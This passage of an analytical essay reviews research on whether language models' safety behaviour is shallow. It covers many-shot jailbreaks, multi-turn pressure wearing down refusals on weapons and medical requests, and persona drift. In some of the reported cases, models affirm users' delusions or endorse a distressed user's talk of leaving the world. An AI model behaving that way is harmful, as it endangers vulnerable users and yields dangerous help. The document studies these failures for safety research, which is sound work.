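Anil and colleagues also tried adding text to the context instead of retraining the model. With about two hundred bad examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies to 61% of a set of requests involving deception. Adding examples of refusals at the start lowered this only to 54%. Adding plain warnings before and after the bad examples lowered it to 2%.

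A warning of this kind is a reminder, and its effect here was 59 points. The model needed the warning only because it had been shown two hundred examples of unsafe behaviour. With a handful of examples, it had behaved safely without any reminder, so the size of the effect alone doesn't show that the model had almost no safe tendencies of its own.

The simple doubling model does not easily explain why the warnings worked so much better than the refusal examples. The refusal examples cut the odds of a harmful reply by a factor of about 1.3, and the warnings by a factor of about 77. If the warnings were more evidence of the same kind, they would have to count for a great many examples. More plausibly, they led the language model to treat the examples already in the prompt as an attempt to mislead it rather than as a record of how the assistant behaves. That would be a change in λ, which the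 doubling model holds fixed.

The warnings' position may matter too, because one of them came at the end. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one safe example after the harmful ones. It describes the harmful examples as gradually moving the model's internal state away from the region associated with refusal, much as fine-tuning would, but only for that context.

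The doubling model is also wrong about the shape of the curve. It gives the ninth example as much effect as the first, whereas under a power law each further example adds less. We would expect this if the examples resemble one another, since the model would learn little from the hundredth that it had not learned from the first ninety-nine. Arora and colleagues derive their formula by assuming identical examples, and add a fitted factor for how much the model learns from each. On artificial data, their formula fitted whole curves about as well as a power law did. When they fitted both formulas to only the first 5% of each curve, theirs predicted the rest more accurately.

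### How instructions fade

Length could weaken a model's behaviour even if nothing in the context encourages misconduct. A common explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token i a score sᵢ and a share of its attention

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Attention shares add up to 1, so new text takes some of the attention that instructions would have received. If all tokens had the same score, a system prompt of 500 tokens would get half the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2.5% in one of 20,000.

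But trained models don't spread their attention evenly. If training gave each token of the system prompt twenty times the weight of every other token, the prompt would keep about a third of the attention even at 20,000 tokens. Models also have many separate attention mechanisms, and some may give instructions a lot of weight while others give them almost none. The arithmetic shows why the prompt's influence could fade, but a model can learn to compensate.

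If a model's safe behaviour fades because its system prompt is far back in the context, the behaviour must have depended on the prompt. A value internalized in the weights has no position in the context, so distance can't weaken it in the same way. But fading can't explain why Fable 5.1, with no system prompt, handled only 60% of conversations about suicide and self-harm appropriately.

### Restating a rule and following it

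A model that breaks a rule late in a conversation may have lost track of the rule, or it may still be able to retrieve the rule but fail to act on it. Zhu and Yuan (2026) separated these two failures in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*. They began each conversation with a lasting rule, such as giving every answer as three bullet points, and continued with related questions that never repeated the rule. They then made two copies of the conversation, asking the next question in one and asking the model to restate the rule in the other.

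The tests covered seven models, between the third and twelfth turns. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best, answering every question properly while keeping to the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this only 62.4% of the time, and the other five scored between 90% and 98%. In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could correctly restate the rule it had just broken. Excluding Gemini, this was still true of 27 of the 32 failures.

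So these models had rarely forgotten the rule. But asking a model to state a rule also prompts it to look for the rule, and the ordinary question in the other copy did not. A model could state the rule when asked and still break it through a lapse of attention, like the coding model that logged customers' names and then correctly explained why it shouldn't have. The test doesn't establish that the rule was active when the model answered the ordinary question, or that the model was indifferent to it.

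Some failures came from a lack of skill. In a longer check on six models, all could still state their numerical rules after 50 turns, but they obeyed them only 79% of the time. Those failures all involved counting something in the model's own answer, and a person who remembers a 200-word limit can also write 230 words by mistake.

Asking a model to restate a rule is also an imperfect test of whether it remembers the rule. In a small check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule but failed to restate it in six of ten cases. In one of the six, it declined to reveal its instructions.

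Conversation length itself had little effect at first, with an average success rate of 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a smaller test of three models, success rates fell more by turn 50. GPT-5.4 dropped from 96% to 82.5% and Gemini from 54% to 32.5%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped only from 100% to 95%. Most people's conversations may therefore be too short for this decline to matter much in the better models.

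Reminders that restated the rule brought full recovery in 53% of Gemini's failed cases and 75% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Repeating the rule at every turn recovered about 62% of the lost compliance on average.

Outdated reminders did harm by overriding what the user had just asked for. In another test, the user changed or withdrew the rule during the conversation. Without a reminder, the models followed the old rule in only one of 35 cases, but when the researchers kept inserting the old rule, the models followed it in 26. A reminder's effect on a model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of whether the model agrees with it.

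None of these rules concerned harm. A model can learn that a user wants three bullet points only from the context, but training should already have taught it not to help somebody build a weapon. Zhu and Yuan's results are therefore better evidence about how models use instructions than about how they hold values.

### A user who keeps asking

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request in conversations of up to 101 turns, 51 of them written by the assistant. A separate classifier judged whether each of the assistant's replies was safe.

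| Safe replies at the 1st, 6th and 51st reply | Medical request | Weapons request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 90% → 46% → 28% | 100% → 55% → 38% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 100% → 43% → 22% | 100% → 61% → 44% |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 85% → 38% → 15% | 100% → 52% → 36% |

Every model was much safer at the start of the conversation than at the end, and much of the decline came within six replies. This is a serious failure, especially on the weapons request. It's less clear how much of the decline was due to length. The user never gave up, so the number of messages, the amount of pressure and the number of unsafe replies already in the context all grew together. Salmani and Lewis say they did not isolate the effect of length.

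The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so a low rate of safe replies at the fifty-first reply could partly reflect an inability to recover from early mistakes, which is a different fault from a gradual weakening of resistance. If a model had a constant 3% chance of giving its first unsafe reply at each turn and never recovered afterwards, only 21% of conversations would still be safe after 51 replies, even though its resistance in those conversations had not weakened. The measured rates fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards, so the real process must be more complicated than this example.

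In support of this, the classifier judged more of the user's messages to be safe over time, yet the assistant's replies kept getting worse. If the assistant had responded only to the latest message, its replies should have improved. Salmani and Lewis suggest that its earlier concessions made further ones more likely, although they note that a message can look innocent to a classifier and still pursue a harmful aim. A gradual change in the character the model is playing could also produce this pattern.

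A useful follow-up would be to replace the assistant's unsafe replies with refusals, keep the user's messages, and see what the model writes next. If the model went back to refusing, its own past replies would be the main cause of the unsafe behaviour. However, the model might detect that it hadn't written the refusals, which could distort the result.

### OpenAI's statements about long conversations

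Developers have seen such declines in their own products. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

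The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so training cannot literally degrade. The model responds differently as the context becomes less like the ones it was trained on. Including long conversations in the training may therefore help.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations that the company had selected because they were likely to cause failures. On a separate set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of responses met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% with the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained the model further and changed the product, for example by directing sensitive conversations to safer models. In 2026 it added the safety summaries that carry facts from one conversation to another.

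A longer conversation can make a model safer or less safe. According to 404 Media, a study of chatbots talking to a user who showed signs of delusion found that the safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on. The newest GPT model and Claude did best, and Grok and Gemini did worst. A longer conversation contains more evidence that the user is unwell, so a model that uses this evidence should grow more careful.

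### Corrections that did not last

A small experiment from November suggests that reminders can wear off quickly. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), simulated users described delusional beliefs to several models, including a Claude Haiku model, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen. The models tended to affirm the beliefs. Telling a model to be honest, pointing out that its replies had made the user more confident, or having it assess its own conduct each made it challenge the user openly. Within a few turns, after the user returned to the subject, the models were affirming the beliefs again.

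The models had the relevant knowledge. When Luthra presented the same claims outside the conversation, the model criticised them correctly. Neither telling it that the user was a senior figure nor removing the emotional content made a clear difference. Luthra ran most of these variations on only one model, so the results are tentative.

Luthra's untested explanation is that the model is following its own earlier replies, and that one correction can't outweigh all of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds that the model will affirm the belief have reached 10 to 1, and an instruction to be honest makes them 40 times lower, or 1 to 4. If each further message from the user doubles the odds, they will be even after two messages and 4 to 1 after four.

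However, the correction leaves honest replies in the context, and these are the most recent replies, so they should count as evidence too. If the model relapses anyway, either the old replies greatly outnumber the new ones or the user's messages influence the model more than its own replies do. Deleting the early affirming replies but keeping the user's messages would distinguish these explanations.

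### How the three views read these results

These findings are good evidence for the view that reliance on reminders shows shallow values. If ordinary safety training makes bad behaviour less likely at the start but leaves the model just as ready to learn it from examples, "a thin habit" is a fair description of what the training produced. The weapons request also supports this view, because the matter is grave, no operator's preference could excuse the failure, and the user mostly just kept asking. Ackerman and Panickssery's result limits this argument by suggesting that the weakness belongs to a particular kind of training, which developers can improve.

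Those who compare models with people can point out that persistence wears people down too, and that Claude 2.0 nearly always behaved safely once it had a warning. The comparison looks weaker for the many-shot results, because reading two hundred transcripts of somebody else's misconduct would not normally make a decent person join in. But the transcripts present the misconduct as the assistant's own, and a person who seemed to remember doing something two hundred times might well conclude that they were the kind of person who does it. A model has no memories outside its context to check this against. That makes the failure easier to understand, though a model that takes its values from whatever past it is given does not hold them very firmly.

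The role-play view explains the many-shot curve most directly, because it treats the examples as evidence about which character is writing. But it can also explain any result afterwards if researchers adjust the odds of each character to fit. It becomes a real theory only if they can use odds estimated in short contexts to correctly predict behaviour in long ones. Arora and colleagues did something like this with artificial data, but their formula describes tasks, and would work equally well if the model had separate habits and no characters.

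## Drift away from the assistant persona

The role-play view would be easier to test if researchers could identify the character a model was writing as without relying on the behaviour they wanted to explain. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe a rough way to do this by looking inside the model, and use it to study persona drift, a model's gradual move away from its default persona during a conversation.

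### A direction that points to the assistant

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, the activations depend on the text and change with every token. Together they make up the model's internal state at that moment. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space, with similar states close together.

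Lu and colleagues mapped this space in three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, which have 27, 32 and 70 billion weights. They drew up 275 roles, ranging from reviewer to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Combining the prompts with 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role. After discarding replies that didn't play the role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in the rest. They did the same for replies the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

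v = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across the roles

A reply with average activations h then has a position along this direction:

position = h · v / |v|

Suppose a state had only two numbers, with the assistant at (8, 3) and the average role at (2, 3). Then v is (6, 0), and a reply at (5, 7) has position 5 on the axis, halfway between the two. The reply's second number is unusual, but it doesn't affect the position.

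The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, leaving the default assistant out of the calculation. In all three models, this direction was close to v, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. So resemblance to the assistant is the largest single difference between characters in these models, even when the researchers don't set out to measure it.

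To check that the direction affects behaviour, they added or subtracted multiples of v while the models wrote. Normally, a model told to be an economist would still say that it was an AI. When the model was pushed away from the assistant persona, it was more likely to invent a human name or a birthplace. When pushed further, some models wrote mystical prose whatever the question was.

Lu and colleagues also tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt assigning a persona likely to answer it. The models gave harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the question. Pushing the models towards the assistant persona reduced this rate considerably, mostly because they gave harmless answers rather than refusing.

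### Where models drift and where they stay

Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The model under test had no system prompt. It stayed close to the assistant persona in coding and writing conversations, but drifted well away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI's own nature. This happened in all three models, but Llama drifted most when discussing AI, and Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because some simulated users asked for a particular literary voice.

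The models drifted without being attacked. One simulated user was a graduate student who felt paralysed by minor criticism from a supervisor. Anthropic, which helped run the research, thinks this kind of drift may be more worrying than deliberate attacks because it can affect people who never tried to cause it. But the model playing the user had instructions to evoke "interesting persona behavior", so it may have pushed harder than most people would.

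The researchers found that a reply's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift could still come from small movements adding up, because messages in one conversation tend to resemble each other and the analysis did not include the model's earlier position as a predictor.

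Still, a change of subject can bring a model back to the assistant persona. In one conversation, a prompt gave Qwen a criminal role, and it answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for some ordinary explanations, and Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's usual range. It refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although nobody had reminded it of any rule.

The finding that coding keeps models in the assistant persona needs some qualification. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real programming sessions, some with thousands of steps, at various points and asked the model a short personal question, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after a real session than after the filler, on a scale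 from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answer was. The drop was often present at the first point they measured, and it did not grow steadily.

A model that named Python as its favourite language counted as having drifted, so the scale measures manner more than safety. The two studies are also compatible, because Lu and colleagues measured activations during the coding, while Ding and colleagues asked the model about something else afterwards. Inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated the expected kind of answer restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. But results from control exchanges suggested that the effect was a generic reset, so the reminder's content may have mattered little.

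### From drift to harmful replies

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to relate a model's distance from the assistant persona to harm. The model first answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then received one of 440 harmful questions. The further its first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often its second answer was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation.

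Models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful replies, but models far from it were not always harmful. A model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far away, and the demon was much more harmful. A model's position on the axis can therefore show that it has left its default persona, but not what has replaced it. The experimenters assigned these roles, so we can't infer from the correlation how often a model that drifts by itself will do harm.

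The evidence for that comes from a few staged conversations. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress became attached to Llama. Llama was cautious at first, but it later claimed to have a special relationship with the user and endorsed the idea when the user spoke of leaving the world behind. In another, the user's family was worried about them, and Qwen told the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In both conversations, the model's activations had moved away from the assistant persona before its worst replies.

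The researchers then tried to prevent the drift by limiting how far the activations could move, a method they call activation capping. Whenever a state falls below a threshold τ on the axis, the method moves it back up to the threshold:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. If τ is 5 and the state's position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the position becomes 5. If the position is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. They applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with a threshold near the assistant's average position.

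Capping reduced harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary for general readers puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Even a 60% cut from a rate between 65% and 89% leaves a rate of about 26% to 36%. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the method might do less well on new prompts.

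When they replayed the staged conversations with capping and the same user messages, the models remained supportive but encouraged the user to seek contact with other people. Capping changes neither the weights nor the context, so the models must still have been able to give these better replies. The drift had not erased what the models had learned in training. Similarly, refusals returned when Zhang and colleagues inserted a new-turn marker.

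None of these three was a frontier model, and the researchers ran them without written reasoning. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, for related behaviour. Another model played users who, over up to 12 turns, increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, expressed affection for it and depended on it. Six of the eight models encouraged this significantly more than they did in matched conversations without the escalation.

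Models from the same company behaved more alike than models from different companies, which suggests that post-training matters more here than model size. It is uncertain how large the effect is, because the two models that graded the replies gave opposite results on 10 of 24 comparisons. Singh and colleagues also measured only what the models wrote, so we can only guess whether the replies came from movement along an axis like Lu's.

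### How firmly post-training holds a model

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to a particular region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there. That description fits all three models, since ordinary conversations were enough to move them.

When the base version of Gemma processed the same role-played replies, its activations had almost the same structure as the post-trained version's. The researchers then pushed two base models towards the assistant and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described helpful occupations, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious callings less often. As the persona selection model would predict, helpful professionals were apparently already among the base models' characters, and post-training added other associations, such as being an AI.

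This is good evidence that the assistant is not a wholly new character, but weaker evidence that the character is unstable after training. A developer could start from a character the base model already knew and still make it very stable. Its stability depends on how easily a model leaves the default persona and how readily it returns, and several results suggest that models do tend to return.

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports drift in the opposite direction. In its tests, prompts told three models to be sarcastic or cold, and the conversations then ran for 100 turns. The models gradually became less sarcastic or less cold, and each moved towards its own default manner. If the default were only one role among equals, there would be no particular reason for a model to return to it.

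Models also tend to settle into characteristic patterns when they talk to each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. When two copies of one model debated, their replies began much like those of other models but then became typical of that model, whatever the topic. The same happened when neither copy had a side to defend.

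When different models debated, each usually moved towards the other. On a scale where 0 is where a model ends up after debating a copy of itself and 1 is where its partner ends up after doing the same, Claude Haiku moved 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. A model's weights therefore affect both where it drifts and how easily other models can move it.

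These end states need not resemble a helpful assistant. Ko and Geiping cite an earlier Anthropic finding that conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4 usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Ko and Geiping themselves mostly measured style, and a model could reliably return to a style without returning to a value.

### An agent that stopped being Paul

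In February 2026, an AI agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as somebody else. It also told its user that it couldn't send messages on the service they were using to talk. The agent had been handling automated checks, in which a program prompted it at intervals to see whether there was anything to do. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the cause to the software, which put Paul's description in the system prompt on the first turn of a session but left it out on later turns, although the conversation history remained.

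This fault allowed a useful experiment because the agent could still read about Paul in the history after the instruction to be Paul was gone.

| Paul's description in the system prompt | What came before the test message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 automated checks | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 automated checks | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | A conversation with a person, rich in details about Paul | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
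| Removed, then restored for the test | Automated checks | 10 of 10 responded as Paul |

More checks did not make failure more likely, so the persona did not wear away gradually. The agent could also maintain the persona for a while without the system prompt if the latest exchange had been about Paul's life rather than a routine check. These exchanges differed in both kind and content, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

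The failure often didn't show until the agents were asked who was speaking. When the user objected, some agents went back to chatting normally, but only 1 of 18 of these answered as Paul when asked, compared with all 17 agents that still had the system prompt. In another test, the user's greeting didn't mention Paul. None of the ten agents behaved oddly, but all ten called themselves Claude when asked.

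Fraile Navarro distinguishes between an identity a model has information about and one it speaks as. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, the models that could restate a rule they had just broken showed a similar gap.

The agents usually needed the reminder to keep acting as Paul, a persona that existed only in the context, but they returned to the Claude persona without one. We would expect this if the model had internalized the Claude persona in post-training. However, the agents still had a system prompt of about 27,000 characters from Claude Code, software built around that persona. Some of them may have been following this prompt, so a cleaner test would remove it. The experiment also didn't measure values, and an agent could stop calling itself Paul without any change in its honesty.

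### Loss of values or change of speaker

Each of the three views can explain drift. If safety training leaves only a thin habit, the habit should weaken in conversations unlike those in training, which may have included few long talks with distressed users. If the assistant's values are real but can be masked, they should reappear when the pressure stops, as happened when Qwen's user asked for ordinary explanations. The role-play view predicts the same return, because a request for an explanation fits the assistant character better than a criminal one, so we can't tell from recovery alone which view is right.

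Some evidence from inside models supports the explanation that the model has shifted to a different persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of a newer Gemma model that predicts which tasks it prefers. On this measure, benign tasks scored 4.52 points higher than harmful ones when the model was the default assistant, but harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher when it was prompted to be evil. A similar predictor that used only the text did not reverse, so the wording alone does not explain the change. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that stayed the same in every persona.

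The change of speaker may be incomplete, though. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, broke down the activations of a small Gemma model into interpretable patterns. When the model played an assigned persona, it kept a core of patterns associated with the assistant, which was absent from characters in stories it wrote. The researchers also identified an immersive state, typical of role-play and fiction, that sometimes appeared without an assigned role when a user expressed strong emotion. Gemma entered this state at once and a Llama model entered it over several turns, and their replies became theatrical. This looks much like the drift in Lu's therapy conversations, and if it is the same state, the drifting model is still partly the assistant.

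The two explanations make different predictions about harmful replies that a model gives while it is still the assistant. A researcher could put the same harmful requests to a model at the start of a conversation and after a long, emotional one, then compare only replies at the same position a on the axis:

P(harmful | a, long conversation) − P(harmful | a, start)

Suppose the overall rate of unsafe replies rises from 2% to 30%. If the whole rise comes from the model shifting to another persona, the rate should stay near 2% among replies that are still at the assistant's usual position. If it is 30% there too, the assistant itself has become less safe, and "loss of values" is the better description, at least for that conversation.

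Position on the axis is too crude a measure to settle this alone, because it doesn't distinguish an angel persona from a demon persona. The researcher should also ask the model who it is and measure its preferences on unrelated matters, such as which harmless tasks it would choose. A new speaker should differ from the assistant on many of these measures at once. An assistant that had only stopped resisting one kind of request would still call itself the assistant and make its usual choices about everything else.

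## What it means that fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas a long conversation can move the model away from the assistant persona without changing them. A small amount of fine-tuning can turn a model that refuses nearly every harmful request into one that answers most of them. Some researchers conclude that safety training is superficial, arguing that if a little further training removes safe behaviour, the original training can't have changed the model much.

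The argument from fine-tuning resembles the argument from reminders, but the evidence is less direct. Deleting a reminder changes only the model's input, whereas fine-tuning produces a different model, and we have to infer from its behaviour what the old one was like.

### How little training it takes

The best-known measurements come from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which tested two 2023 models on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. A GPT-4 judge gave its worst score to 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies before fine-tuning and to 88.8% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. For Llama 2, the rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make these models safe, so Qi and colleagues suggested that safety training had made only "relatively surface-level changes".

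They also found a smaller loss of safety behaviour when the new training data contained nothing harmful. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in newer models, using a different judge.

| Model | Harmless training data | Harmful replies before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | General instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |
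| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | School maths | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Database queries | 0% | 12.4% |

I would expect harmful examples to teach harmful behaviour, whatever the model was like before.

Losing safety behaviour after fine-tuning on harmless data is better evidence for the shallow view, because training a model to summarize dialogues, for example, doesn't teach it to help criminals. But ordinary instruction datasets still favour compliance, because the assistant does what the user asked in nearly every example and the model gets almost no practice at declining.

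Adding some safety examples to the harmless data helps only partly. With 250 examples, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on general instructions fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, and using 1,000 did not lower it further. The choice of examples seems to matter more than their number. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that a small set works well if it contains clear refusals and covers many kinds of harm.

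Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a survey of 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion weights, also warns that post-training a model, or training it to imitate another, may systematically weaken its safety.

### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trace the loss to the sizes of the datasets. They treat a model as a way of compressing all the text it has learned from. From this they derive that a small disturbance, such as a little fine-tuning, affects the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

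|Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ ≈ the same value for every dataset i

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and ΔKLᵢ is the change in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and that dataset. If the pretraining text were 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the same disturbance would move the model 10,000 times as far from the safety data as from the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

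In the experiments, small models trained on up to 10,000 safe replies and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models given more safe replies were safer before the unsafe training but less safe after it. Safety also fell faster at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If this held for today's largest models, more safety training of the same kind would be a poor defence. But the largest model tested had 7 billion weights, and the derivation ignores the order of training because it treats all the datasets as if the model compressed them together.

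*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account and suggests that some training examples do more than others to return a model to its behaviour before safety training. The examples with the strongest effect are those whose targets differ most from what the safe model would have written.

Ji and colleagues also trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, and the models lost their positive tone in the same way that safety-trained models lost their safe behaviour. The tendency to revert towards pretrained behaviour therefore affects writing style as well as safety, so it can't by itself show that safety training is unusually shallow.

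### Comparing safety with other traits

With enough fine-tuning, a developer can remove almost anything a model has learned, so it is more useful to ask whether safety behaviour is easier to remove than a skill or another trait that took similar effort to teach.

In a hypothetical experiment, two developers each teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to translate into Danish, using 10,000 examples for each task. They then count how many contrary examples it takes to halve the model's score on each task.

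| | To halve safe replies | To halve correct translations | Safety relative to translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 examples | 50 examples | equally durable |
| Model B | 50 examples | 2,000 examples | 40 times easier to remove |

A researcher who measured only safety would get the same result for both models and might call both shallow. But safety in model A is as firm as anything else the developer taught, and only model B has a problem specific to safety. For a fair comparison, the fine-tuning examples must contradict each behaviour equally, so the researcher should test the translation skill by fine-tuning on wrong translations, not unrelated chat.

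Some real skills are at least as fragile as safety behaviour. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and then trained it for 62,500 steps to answer questions about them. When they went on to train it on questions about new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

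Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Remain But Access Fails*, found an even faster loss. They taught a model to plan tasks with a set of software tools, using three training methods, and it got 77% to 84% of the plans exactly right. When they then trained it on different tools, its score on the old ones fell to zero within ten steps, even though the training wasn't meant to remove the skill. By comparison, the safety of Llama 2 looks fairly sturdy, since most of its replies were still safe after a full pass of training on harmless instructions. But the planning test was stricter, because one wrong detail fails a whole plan, whereas a model can refuse in many acceptable ways.

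In *Safety at One Shot*, training on database queries raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies from 0% to 15.4%, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed at 45.8%. Safety was easier to disturb than knowledge. But the model had learned that knowledge by pretraining on a vast amount of text, so the two took different amounts of effort to teach.

A fair comparison requires that equal effort went into training the two traits, and none of these studies ensured that. Together, they still make model A the more likely description. Much of what a model learns late in training is easy to remove, and it usually learns safety late.

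### Whether the safe behaviour is gone or out of reach

A low score after fine-tuning may mean that the model has lost what the test measures, or that it has only stopped using it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at one point in training is not enough to determine which.

Zheng and colleagues separated these in their experiment with invented people. They retrained the model briefly on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% early in the new training and was still 96% at the end. The retraining contained nothing about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts.

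Fine-tuning can restore safety behaviour as easily as it removes it. In the same study, fine-tuning on ten examples lowered Llama 2's safety score from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning on ten different ones raised it back to about 99%. Zhang, He and colleagues used a single, carefully selected safety example to lower Llama 3.1's rate of harmful replies to 0%, after harmful fine-tuning had raised it from 1.5% to 95.5%.

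Refusing is very easy to teach, so the examples used to repair the model may have taught it again from scratch rather than revived values that had survived underneath. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of a Llama 3 model's replies to harmful instructions opened with the same few words. When they trained models to give one fixed refusal, the models learned it almost perfectly within roughly 100 steps, about as quickly as they learned a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject. Some of the repaired models in *Safety at One Shot* also ended up safer than they had been before fine-tuning. Mistral's rate of harmful replies was 23.6% originally, 98.5% after fine-tuning and 16.4% after repair, and a return to its old values would not explain the improvement on 23.6%.

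A control would help settle this. A researcher could give the same safety examples to a model that never had safety training and calculate

saving = 1 − (examples needed to restore safety) / (examples needed to teach it from scratch)

Suppose fine-tuning removes a model's safety behaviour and ten examples restore it. If teaching the behaviour from scratch takes 1,000 examples, restoring it takes 99% fewer, and most of the earlier training must have survived. If teaching it from scratch also takes ten, we can't tell from the quick recovery how much survived.

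Qiu and colleagues also tested reminders. Their model's score on one set of 408 requests had dropped to zero, but when they added the name of the correct tool to each request, it got 69.85% of the plans exactly right. The original model, without the training, got none right even with the names. So the trained model had kept most of the skill and needed a cue to use it, although the name also revealed part of the answer. With more training on other tools, the cue worked less well, and under one of the methods it stopped working entirely.

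Here a large reminder effect was evidence that the model still had something, and the effect's disappearance was evidence that the model had lost it. The same test would work for safety. If a reminder restored refusals in a fine-tuned model but did much less for a model that had never had safety training, the fine-tuned model had probably kept more of its safety training than its unprompted behaviour suggested.

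### Explanations last longer than stock refusals

The kind of safe reply a model learns also affects how well its safety behaviour survives further training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, the researchers trained some models to give stock refusals and others to give replies that explained what was harmful about the particular request. They then trained all the models on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the rate of harmful replies before and after this further training, and the share of previously safe replies that were no longer safe afterwards.

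| Model | Stock refusals | Safe replies lost | Specific explanations | Safe replies lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 49% → 75% | 50% | 29% → 59% | 42% |
| Mistral (7B) | 24% → 87% | 82% | 11% → 70% | 67% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 42% → 80% | 65% | 35% → 61% | 39% |

Explanations held up better than ordinary refusals in all three models. This fits the idea that teaching reasons produces firmer behaviour, but the explanations were also much longer and closer to how the models already wrote, and the study did not separate these causes. The improvement was also modest. After harmless training, every model still gave harmful replies to more than half of the test requests.

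### Reasoning past a refusal

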